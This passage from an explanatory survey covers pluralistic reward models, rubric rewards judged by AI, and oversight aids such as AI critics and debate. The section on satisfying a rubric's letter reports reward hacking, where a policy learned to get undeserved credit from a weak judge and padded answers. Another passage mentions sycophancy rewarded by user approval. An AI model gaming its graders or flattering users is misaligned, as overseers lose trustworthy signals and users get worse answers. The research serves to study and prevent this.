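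The method is an approximation that builds the set one reward model at a time. The first model learns from the vote shares, and each later model learns from the remaining errors. The method readjusts the weights after every addition. It needs several judgements of each pair, so it can't use datasets that keep only the majority's answer.

On four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two to four reward models were often enough to match the votes better than any single reward that always backs one side of a pair, and the improvement levelled off at about six models. That single reward is easy to beat because it can't predict a split vote. When a pair splits 73 to 27, siding with the majority leaves it wrong by 27 points, whereas an ordinary reward model predicts a share through the logistic curve and could predict 73% exactly. The result supports using several policies to represent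 a divided public, but it doesn't show that several reward models predict votes better than one standard reward model.

The rewards in the set may also not correspond to any real groups. Halpern and colleagues accept that different populations can produce the same pairwise votes, and that developers would need rankings or best-of-several choices to tell those populations apart.

### A reward for each person

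Learning a complete reward model from one user's choices would take far more comparisons than most users will ever make. Park and colleagues analyse a solution much like the shared traits above, but with a short profile for every person. A shared model turns each response into $k$ traits, and person $i$'s reward is

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \theta_{ij}\,\psi_j(x,y)$$

where $\psi_j(x,y)$ is how much of trait $j$ the response has and $\theta_{ij}$ is how much the person cares about it. Suppose a language model describes each response with 4,096 numbers, and 1,000 people each need a reward. Separate rewards would require about 4.1 million weights. With ten shared traits, the total falls to about 51,000, and a new user adds only ten.

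Park and colleagues' error bound has one part that shrinks as the whole population makes more comparisons, and another that shrinks only as the individual user makes more. The individual part is roughly proportional to the number of traits, $k$, divided by the number of comparisons the user makes, so a profile with twice as many traits needs about twice as many comparisons from each user. These theoretical results assume that a few traits can describe everybody, and that the people in the training data vary along all of them. Someone who cares about a trait that hardly any evaluator cared about would get a poor profile however many questions they answered.

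Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tries something more modest, which is to correct for how each person uses a rating scale. It treats a person's rating as $\alpha_j$ times a shared reward model's score, plus a baseline $\beta_j$. A generous rater has a high baseline, and someone who uses the whole scale has a large multiplier. Estimates from a few ratings are unreliable, so the method moves them towards the population average. The weight on the person's own estimate is

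$$\omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}$$

where $\tau^2$ is how much people truly vary and $V_j$ is the uncertainty in this person's estimate. Suppose baselines vary between people with a standard deviation of 12 points, and one person's ratings vary around their own baseline with a standard deviation of 24. After four ratings, the weight is 0.5. If those ratings average 20 points above the shared model's predictions, the method raises future predictions by 10. After 16 ratings, the weight would be 0.8.

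Raj tested this on 1,394 participants in PRISM, whose ratings run from 1 to 100:

| Prediction method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| One scale correction for everybody | 25.5 points |
| A separate correction for each person | 23.7 points |
| Separate corrections moved towards the average | 23.3 points |

The last method reduced the error by 8.6%. It began to beat the shared correction at five ratings per person, while unadjusted personal corrections needed about 20 to match the shared correction. At around three ratings, the last method did slightly worse than the shared correction, so Raj recommends waiting until each person has given five ratings.

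Accuracy at predicting which response a person would prefer stayed at 68.3%, because PEBS raises or stretches all of a person's scores together, which leaves their order unchanged. Most of the improvement PEBS did make came from the baselines alone. It can therefore correct for disagreement that arises because one psychiatrist gives nearly every response a 2, but it can't capture the difference between a user who wants religious comfort and one who doesn't.

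Although the method improved predictions on average, it made them worse for 28% of people. It changes the estimates most for people who gave few ratings. If minorities are over-represented in that group, the method will make unusual people look more typical than they are, and Raj advises developers to check for this.

A third approach puts a person's earlier choices in the model's input and lets it infer their tastes without any retraining. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, trained a small GPT-2 model to do this with data from 42 people who had chosen between pairs of foods. They then tested it on people it had not seen:

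| Earlier choices in the input | Accuracy from choices alone | Accuracy with response times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

Response times helped because quick decisions tend to indicate strong preferences, as Echenique and colleagues explain. Sun and colleagues argue that adapting to unfamiliar people from choices alone is fundamentally impossible, but their proof covers a simplified, one-layer model that has to decode every new person in the same fixed way. If people follow the Bradley-Terry formula, ordinary statistical fitting can recover a person's reward from enough varied choices.

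The experiment also differs greatly from chatbot use. Each participant had already rated every food, and the model received those ratings, so it only had to learn how the person combined them. There are no such user ratings for the components of a reply that hasn't been written yet. The main comparison is between versions with and without response times, so it does not show how much either improves on a single reward shared by everyone.

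### Reasons to exaggerate

When a developer combines several people's rewards, each person can gain influence by overstating their view. Suppose nine evaluators rate a reply at 40 and a tenth honestly rates it at 60, for an average of 42. If the tenth reports 100 instead, the average rises to 46. Max-min training tempts groups to understate their satisfaction, because it optimises the policy for whichever group seems least satisfied.

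Park and colleagues borrow a remedy from auction theory, where the right payment rule makes honest bidding the best strategy. In their scheme, evaluators report how much they like each possible answer by assigning it a probability. Each evaluator wants the combined opinion to be close to their own, but also faces a cost that depends on the reports. The researchers prove that a suitable cost makes honest reporting the best strategy for every evaluator, and that the combined opinion then maximises total welfare.

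A company could adjust its contractors' pay in this way, although the proof makes specific assumptions about what they care about. Charging millions of people for tapping thumbs-up would be much harder. A purely personal reward largely removes the problem, because someone who misreports their tastes mostly makes their own answers worse.

### Choosing an answer from several rewards

Some products have room for only one policy, so the developer must merge the rewards again. Park and colleagues study a family of rules that shows what is at stake:

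$$\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha(r_1,\dots,r_N) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i}\Big)$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the rule becomes the ordinary average. When $\alpha$ is very negative, the result is close to the least satisfied person's reward, and when it is very large, to the most satisfied person's. Suppose one reply gives two people rewards of 0 and 2, and another gives both of them 0.8. The first reply has the higher average, 1 to 0.8. With $\alpha=-2$, the first reply scores about 0.34 and the second still scores 0.8, so the second wins. Every rule in the family meets the same fairness conditions, so those conditions can't determine $\alpha$, and more preference data can't either.

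A developer with several policies has other options. Halpern and colleagues describe four, drawing on earlier work by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues. The bereavement example shows how much these options differ when 60% of users like religious comfort best and 40% like secular comfort best.

Showing several answers gives everybody their favourite, but some people will also see one they dislike. This suits brainstorming or a policy question, where seeing the range of opinion is part of the purpose, but a grieving person may not want to compare several messages of condolence. This approach also treats every view in the set as worth showing.

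The system can instead combine the answers into one statement that most people could accept, as the Habermas Machine tries to do for groups. This suits decisions people have to make together, but for a private question it may bring back the bland compromise that Borda scoring favours and leave out strong minority views entirely.

Matching the reply to the user is the only option that could give each person just their favourite reply. It requires either a preference the user has stated or a learned profile of them. For someone grieving a death, a reply that wrongly guesses their religion could be worse than a neutral one.

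With random sampling, the system writes religious comfort 60% of the time and secular comfort 40%. Unlike a maximal lottery, this gives the minority's favourite a share of the answers. But if the system doesn't know who is asking, only $0.6^2+0.4^2$, or 52%, of users get the reply they like best, compared with 60% if everyone gets religious comfort. The developer has to decide whether treating the minority more fairly is worth disappointing more people. Halpern and colleagues recommend sampling mainly for creative work, where variety is valuable in itself.

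### Existing views and shared limits

A system that matches its answers to each user may also reinforce what they already believe. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o showed how approval from users can reward agreement, and when a reward is learned from one user's approval, there is no feedback from other users to offset this. Partly for this reason, Halpern and colleagues keep their sets of rewards small, so that users choose among a few broad viewpoints instead of getting a model shaped entirely around themselves. This is a sensible precaution, but their experiments don't test whether it prevents echo chambers.

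Some preferences should have no influence at all. If a few evaluators wanted instructions for building a weapon, max-min training could identify them as the worst-off group and train the policy to satisfy them. Halpern and colleagues offer a partial safeguard. They measure how often each reward disagrees with a randomly chosen evaluator, and prove that a developer can remove the most extreme rewards while limiting how much worse the rest match the votes. But because this test measures how unpopular a reward is rather than how dangerous, it could remove the reward of a small religious community and keep a harmful preference that many people share.

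A more direct approach is to apply one safety standard to every user and use personal rewards only to choose among the responses that pass it. This requires separate safety judgements, because a reward fitted to mixed labels can favour a harmful response for being helpful, as the jailbreak results showed. Developers must also decide which preferences are matters of safety and which are matters of taste. Halpern and colleagues list group-specific safety policies among the uses of matching, and an app for children could reasonably have stricter rules than one for doctors. But a user's own profile is a poor basis for relaxing those rules, since the people who most want a rule relaxed include those it is meant to stop.

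For highly contested questions, Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, is often safer than reproducing the split in public opinion. They also warn that frequent refusals make a system less useful, and that an answer can look neutral while its framing favours one side.

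## Rubrics, automatic checks and AI judges

A pairwise comparison records which answer an expert prefers but not why, and training more reward models on the same comparisons doesn't supply the missing reasons. A rubric records some of those reasons by replacing "which is better?" with narrower questions, such as "does this legal memo cite the current statute?"

An expert's comparison covers only two responses, but once an expert has written a rubric for a prompt, a judge, usually an AI model, can use it to mark every response the policy writes to that prompt. The quality of the reward therefore depends on the criteria and on how well the judge interprets them.

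### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe a typical pipeline, which they built at the data company Scale AI:

1. A language model reads a question and a reference answer, then writes a list of criteria, usually seven or eight. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. Human experts can also write the list.
2. An AI judge decides whether a response meets each criterion.
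3. A formula combines the marks into a reward between 0 and 1:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

Here $c_j(x,y)$ is 1 if response $y$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and criteria for avoiding a pitfall 0.9.

4. The policy writes 16 responses to each question, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

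One of their medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood needs in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units for a full correction, but the reference answer recommends about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric has seven criteria worth 5.3 points in total. A response that applied the formula correctly but recommended all 780 units would still earn 1.7 points, or 32%.

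The weights also decide between responses that are good in different ways. Take again the user who asks whether to move a parent with dementia into a care home, and suppose the rubric has four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Response P | Response Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives accurate costs | 4 | Yes | No |
| Explains waiting lists | 2 | Yes | No |
| Acknowledges how hard the decision is | 3 | No | Yes |
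| Suggests ways to manage at home | 3 | No | Yes |
| Total | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Both responses get a reward of 0.5, so training treats them as equally good, although they would help different people. If the developer raised the weight on sympathy from 3 to 4, Q would get 54% and P 46%. The result is again a single number, which can still favour one group of users over another. But anyone who reads the rubric can see that accurate costs count for a third more than sympathy, and can object. An ordinary reward model makes the same kind of trade-off, but it is hard to find among billions of parameters.

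A weighted sum also lets good marks make up for bad ones, as the sodium bicarbonate question shows. To stop correct arithmetic from offsetting a dangerous dose, a developer has to give no reward unless the dose is safe.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating from 1 to 10. In their tests, this worked better than the formula, but it again hides the trade-offs inside a model.

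### Where automatic checks fit

As Gunjal and colleagues point out, a verifiable reward is a rubric with a single criterion, such as "the final answer is 42" or "the program passes its tests", which a program can mark. Other rewards leave more to judgement:

| Reward | What it measures | What sets the trade-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable reward | One requirement, such as passing a set of tests | Nothing, because there is only one requirement |
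| Rubric | Several requirements written for one prompt | The weights its author chose, or the judge |
| Multi-attribute reward model | The same few qualities for every prompt, such as accuracy and clarity | Chosen weights, or a formula fitted to people's ratings |
| Ordinary reward model | Overall preference | A model fitted to people's comparisons |

When a program can check the output, it tends to be a better choice than an AI judge. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming conversations they created with simulated users. Selecting the conversations by running candidate solutions against tests raised the model's average score on three benchmarks from 21.0 to 34.0. Having an AI judge compare the solutions with the correct answer instead raised it to only 25.0.

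Developers have used much more compute for reinforcement learning since they adopted automatic checks. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, took about 5% as many GPU-hours as the model's pre-training. For Beam, an October 2026 model, it took more than 1.7 times as many GPU-hours as pre-training. But a weak check is easy to pass, as the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues showed.

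Multi-attribute reward models fall in the middle of the range. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) had ten AI judges each score one quality, such as truthfulness or conciseness, and fitted a formula that turned the ten scores into an overall rating. The formula explained about 58% of the variation in the target ratings, compared with 50% for a simple average of the judges' scores and 35% for the best single judge.

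These ratings came from a language model playing 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, so the result is weak evidence about real people. It does show that using several scores can't remove disagreement between raters. The formula explained about 70% of the variation when predicting the average rating of all 14 characters, and less when predicting the rating of one drawn at random. Harmlessness was among the qualities that contributed least to the predictions. A developer who learns the weights from ratings may therefore end up with a small weight on safety, perhaps only because few of the rated prompts were dangerous.

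### Gains from rubric training

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. On 1,000 conversations held out from training, the results were:

| How the policy learned | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| AI judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| AI judge's overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
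| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge either a reference answer or a rubric written without one added about 8 points. A rubric based on a reference answer added 12. Much of the benefit therefore comes from telling the judge what a good answer contains, whether through a reference answer or a rubric. The model-written rubrics did about as well as the human-written ones.

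GPT-4o-mini both gave the rewards during training and graded the results, so the policy may partly have learned to produce answers that this judge scores highly. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, avoids this problem because its answers are fixed. Rubric training still beat training on the judge's ratings without a rubric on this test, but only by up to 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

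The weights mattered little. Removing the importance labels raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while removing the pitfalls left it unchanged. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each question.

Rubrics suit instruction following because a request often contains its own criteria, such as a word limit or a required format. *Rubric-Based Benchmarking and Reinforcement Learning for Advancing LLM Instruction Following* (2025), from Meta, introduces a benchmark of more than 1,600 prompts with expert-curated rubrics. Training with rubric rewards improved a model's score on the benchmark by 6.7 percentage points.

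Some developers combine rubrics with comparisons. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (Breunig, 2025) describes how Moonshot did this to train its open-weight model Kimi K2. One copy of the model wrote responses, and another compared them in pairs against rubrics covering qualities such as clarity and relevance. To make the model a competent judge, Moonshot first trained it on a mixture of preference datasets, so human comparisons still shaped the reward indirectly.

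### What 99.8% agreement measures

The highest agreement figures for expert work come from a Google DeepMind benchmark. In *MKA*, Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) collected 200 professional tasks that involve material such as blueprints, X-rays and maps. Professionals with at least five years' experience wrote the tasks, and a second expert in the same job reviewed each one. The rubrics contain 14,284 criteria, an average of 71 per task, weighted from 1 to 5.

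The AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, can view the finished files and run code to inspect a spreadsheet's formulas. It isn't given the source material, because each criterion states the value or property to look for. To test the judge, three experts independently marked one piece of AI work for each of 50 tasks. They agreed with one another on 99.8% of criteria, and the judge agreed with them on 96.2%. Random marking with the same pass rates would have produced about 58% agreement.

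GDPval's experts agreed only 71% of the time, but that figure and MKA's near-unanimous agreement measure different things. GDPval's experts judged which of two whole pieces of work was better, so each had to decide how much a wrong total mattered compared with a confusing layout. In MKA, the rubric's author had already made that decision by choosing the criteria and weights, so the three experts only had to say whether, for instance, a cell contained the stated number. Singh and colleagues say near-unanimity is to be expected with objective checks like these.

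The study also narrowed what the experts marked by using only criteria with weights of 3 to 5, about 52% of the total, and dropping some redundant checks that good work had passed. The psychiatrists who disagreed despite a shared rubric were marking qualities such as empathy, which can't be checked against a stated value. A fairer comparison would be to have several experts write their own rubrics for the same task, then test whether those rubrics rank the same pieces of work in the same order. GDPval's public tasks come with expert-written rubrics, so researchers could start by checking whether these agree with the experts' overall verdicts.

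The judge's remaining errors are more often lenient than strict. It passed 7.1% of the criteria that most experts had marked as failed, and failed 2.1% of those that most had marked as passed. At an overall rate of one error in 26, a typical task with 71 criteria would contain two or three wrong marks. These errors matter little for a benchmark, since the judge's total scores closely tracked the experts' (correlation 0.97), but they could matter a great deal in training, because the policy would learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly passes.

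In MKA, an expert spent three to eight hours on each task, including gathering the files, solving the task and writing the rubric. At that rate, the 30,000 hours needed for 30,000 hour-long comparisons would produce between 3,750 and 10,000 such tasks. Each rubric could then be used to mark any number of responses without more expert time.

### Satisfying the letter of a rubric

Training against a rubric can go wrong because the judge misapplies it or because the rubric leaves something out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in medicine and science. They trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models from different companies then graded the same responses.

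Before training, the weak judge agreed with this panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. During training, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the judge had just begun to pass and measured the share that all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

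By the end of training, most of what the policy had learned from the weak judge was how to get undeserved credit. A judge's accuracy on ordinary responses can therefore greatly overstate its accuracy on responses from a policy trained to score well with it. The same caution applies to MKA's 96.2%, because the models being marked had not been trained against that judge.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, but the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of cases, a criterion had several requirements and the judge accepted a response that met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response had only implied or left out. In the rest, it accepted a related idea in place of the right one. Splitting criteria into smaller parts should help with the first kind. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), a study of expert-written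 rubrics from the data company Surge AI, lists such splitting among the design choices that affect the quality of the reward.

A developer can also stop training before the policy gets worse. Mahmoud and colleagues collected the policy's responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely the policy was to produce the same responses without it. This gap shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's scores. The method needs no outside judge. The weak judge's scores kept rising, so they didn't show when to stop.

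Better judging didn't solve the second problem. After medical training with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. Their ratings on a seven-point scale suggest why:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
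| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90% of the weight in these rubrics went to things a response should contain, and less than 9% to things it should avoid. The policy could therefore gain points by adding facts, disclaimers and headings. In the care-home example, a rambling response that covered all four criteria would earn all 12 points, even if half of its other claims were false.

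It is much harder to list every way an answer could mislead than to list what a good answer should contain. In tests by Gunjal and colleagues, adding negative criteria written by a model made no difference. Criteria aimed at mistakes the policy actually makes might work better.

All the evaluators in this experiment were AI models, and Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence about the rubrics' structure correlational. However, a bias towards length can't explain the result, because AI judges usually favour longer answers and these judges preferred the shorter ones without the rubric.

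### Judges that prefer AI writing

*Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* (Wolfe) lists several known biases of AI judges. They may favour a response because of its position in the prompt, because of its length or because they wrote it themselves, and they struggle to judge answers to questions they can't solve. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) found that a classifier could partly predict a judge's scores from the rubric alone, without seeing any response. This could simply mean that some criteria are harder to meet. The paper's more worrying finding is that judges often failed to change their verdict when the researchers reversed the response or the criterion.

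In a study first reported in September 2026, Li and colleagues at Meta tested whether such judges recognise expert writing. They removed one section from each of a set of computer science papers and asked a model to write a replacement of about the same length. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 served as both writers and judges. Depending on the pairing, the judge chose the AI's section over the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, even though the researchers showed each pair in both orders. With a standard model-written rubric, the judge chose the AI's section every time.

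The rubrics help explain this. They listed the claims, methods and results a section should convey, so sections written to summarise the whole paper scored higher. Human authors lost marks for details they had deliberately left out.

Li and colleagues then had a model repeatedly revise the instructions for writing rubrics, so that expert originals would score higher than AI replacements. On five papers that the revisions hadn't used, the originals went from 4.2 points behind the replacements to 2.8 points ahead. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model with the new rubrics and repeated the process to catch its remaining weaknesses. On a scale where the human originals score 10, the model's score rose from 8.1 to 9.6 for paper sections and from 2.8 to 8.2 for stories. For Wikipedia articles, its score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9.

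One rubric wasn't enough in the first round of training. The model scored 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained on, better than the human authors, but its score on the next set fell from 10.4 to 7.0. The story-writing model also began to write sentences averaging 27 words, compared with 17 in the originals. A small program that rewarded human-like sentence lengths, paragraphs and punctuation brought the average down to 20 without lowering the rubric score. Automatic checks can cover properties that an AI judge tends to miss.

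There is little evidence from human readers that the repair works. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) points out that it consists of 38 judgements, 18 of them by researchers reading sections of their own papers. Readers preferred the trained model's writing in 35 of the 38 cases, but they were comparing it with writing from the same model before training, so we don't know how it compares with the original sections.

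The method also assumes that the expert text is better. A rubric designed to score human writing higher might reward human style rather than quality. However, Li and colleagues found that human authors' lead over GPT-5.6 was larger for well-written papers (1.39 points) than for poorly written ones (0.37), which suggests that the rubrics measure at least some quality.

Other studies compared AI judges' preferences with people's. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, but an AI judge rated them 310 for overall usefulness on a chess-style scale and GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490. The judge was moderately good at assessing whether a review covered the expected papers, and worse at assessing whether its claims had support. In the blog post *on slop 1*, one writer preferred human text to an AI rewrite in 90% of blind comparisons, while an AI judge preferred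 the human text in 5%. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI graded AI models by hand on tasks from its own work and found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

An AI judge's preference for AI text does not prove bias, because the AI's work is sometimes better. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews of journal articles with reviews by well-paid human experts, and the AI reviews did better on every measure. According to *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026), former journal editors preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases, as did an AI judge. To check for bias, developers need some human verdicts on the same kind of work, and new ones as the policy changes.

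### Written principles as a general rubric

A rubric written for one medical question can include the correct drug dose, but someone has to write a new rubric for every question. A general principle such as "choose the less harmful response" applies to all questions but leaves the judge much more to decide. Mahmoud and colleagues trace rubric rewards back to Constitutional AI, a method that uses a fixed set of such principles.

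*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) introduced a way to train a model with AI feedback based on written principles. The model first criticised and rewrote its own responses using the principles, then trained on the rewritten versions. Next, an AI model compared pairs of responses according to a principle, and its choices replaced human judgements of harmlessness in the reward model's training data. The reward model still reduced these comparisons to one score, so the method kept most of the problems of an ordinary reward model.

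Developers can also use principles to teach models. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which cut the models' own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits. Similarly, with Meta's writing rubrics, training on one set of criteria didn't carry over to the next.

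*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues, more radically, that preferences are the wrong target, partly because a ranking of options leaves out the reasons and values behind it, and partly because some values have no common scale. It proposes that an AI system should instead follow norms suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those norms. We already judge many professionals this way. A good doctor follows medical standards, even when a patient would prefer antibiotics that won't work.

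This could resolve some of the disagreements that a single reward cannot capture. Religious and secular evaluators who want different replies for a bereaved user might still agree that an assistant shouldn't assume a stranger's religion. If so, both groups would accept a neutral reply, or a question about what the user would find comforting, even though neither ranks it first.

But people also disagree about norms. Some users think an assistant should volunteer unwelcome facts about a parent's illness, and others think it should wait until someone asks. Even people who accept both honesty and kindness as norms may weigh them differently when the two conflict. Negotiation would then need a rule for settling disputes, and the problems of voting would return, with norms as the candidates. But there would be far fewer norms than possible responses, and people could discuss them before voting.

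### Who writes the criteria

Comparisons give every evaluator a small influence on the reward, whereas a rubric applies its author's choices to every response, and the data may not show that other people would have chosen differently. In MKA, one professional wrote each rubric and another reviewed it. Gunjal and colleagues mostly used OpenAI's models to write theirs, Moonshot scored Kimi K2 against its own rubrics, and Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution. Patients, clients and ordinary users had no direct part in most of these choices.

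This is less of a problem for factual criteria. If a tax calculation has one correct result, it hardly matters which accountant writes the criterion, and a second accountant can catch mistakes. It matters much more who decides whether a response about a care home should earn three points for sympathy or four, because training in accounting or medicine doesn't settle that question.

Publishing a rubric would let outsiders challenge it, but it would also let developers train on the test. Google DeepMind therefore keeps MKA's 200 tasks private and has released ten others as examples. This reason for secrecy doesn't apply to rubrics used for training, although companies may still want to keep those from competitors.

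A developer could also ask several people from different backgrounds to write criteria for the same prompt independently. Criteria that nearly everyone includes could apply to all users. Where the writers disagree only about weights, the developer could keep several sets of weights, much like separate rewards for different groups, and let users choose between them. In the care-home example, one set would favour the response with costs and waiting lists, and another the response with sympathy and help at home. Comparing the lists would also show how far experts agree about what good work requires, which MKA's 99.8% doesn't measure.

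## Helping human evaluators with AI

When rubrics are used, an AI judge usually does the marking. Research on scalable oversight often keeps a person as the judge and uses AI to improve the information they base their judgement on. The rest of RLHF can stay the same, since a reward model still learns from people's choices. The aim is to catch the kind of mistakes that hurried evaluators missed in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

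### Critiques that point to possible errors

In an early large test at OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). It reads a question and an answer and comments on quoted passages of the answer. An evaluator can check these comments before rating the answer.

Training a critic raises a familiar difficulty, because people also have to judge whether its critiques are right. OpenAI made this easier by planting the errors:

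1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. OpenAI asked them to check that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts.
2. The same contractors rated several critiques of the altered code, knowing which bugs a good critique should mention.
3. OpenAI trained the critic on these ratings with ordinary RLHF.

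CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help. These contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. When the errors were ChatGPT's own rather than planted, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false ones, and McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would produce the best training data. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete critiques than contractors working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. Their edited critiques included fewer invented or trivial problems than CriticGPT's did.

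The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, people who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. This comparison favours the critic, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, and some readers may have believed false criticisms.

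McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI did not test whether labels from AI-assisted evaluators produce a better policy than labels from unassisted ones, because running RLHF on both would have cost too much. They warn that an AI critic could remove some human biases but introduce new ones, and that consistent biases in the labels may make RLHF worse.

If a critique is too hard to check, another critique can examine it. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tried this with people and suggests that it helps because each level of critique moves attention from details to more general principles. That shift could be a weakness when the error is in a detail.

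### Showing evidence or showing a verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested which parts of an AI fact-checker's output are useful. The fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Nine groups saw different parts or arrangements of this output while judging sentences from Google's Gemini models, and a tenth group saw none of it. Everyone could do their own online research, so the group without AI help was a fair baseline.

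The main comparison covered 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence. Unaided people were right 69.3% of the time. Search results and quotations raised this to 73.3%, and no other version produced a significant gain. People who also saw the reasoning and verdict were right 84–86% of the time when the fact-checker was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong.

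The benefit disappeared with practice. When the researchers returned to the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped significantly on the low-confidence sentences, and showing the full output with its verdict and confidence made people less accurate. A developer would therefore have to keep testing a helper as evaluators improve.

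### Two models argue before a judge

With only one AI critic, no other model challenges its mistakes. Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, adds an opponent. Two copies of a model are assigned different answers to a question and defend them over several rounds. A judge then reads the transcript and picks an answer. In training, the winning debater would get the reward. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute, so that honesty is the best way to win.

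Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,300 words. The debaters could read the story, but the judges could not. Each debater wrote up to 150 words in each of three rounds, and software marked whether its quotations matched the text. In the baseline, a single adviser argued for an answer that was wrong half the time.

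| What judges had | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| A single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |

In tests with AI judges, making a single adviser more persuasive lowered the judges' accuracy, while making both debaters more persuasive raised it. This is the best reason to prefer debate to a single adviser.

However, people with unlimited time to read the stories would probably have scored at least 89%. Debate let judges get close to that from a transcript of no more than 900 words, so it saved time but did not make them more accurate than careful readers. The result also relied on checked quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was true.

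More recent studies asked whether debate can correct beliefs people already hold. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. About half began with a false general belief about their topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, while with a single adviser it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

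The group that read debates started lower, which left it more room to improve. With about 100 people per experiment, its final lead of 9 points could easily be due to chance. The study also compared people with their own earlier guesses, so it doesn't show whether a few minutes with a search engine would have worked as well. A confidence-weighted vote among several people did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing.

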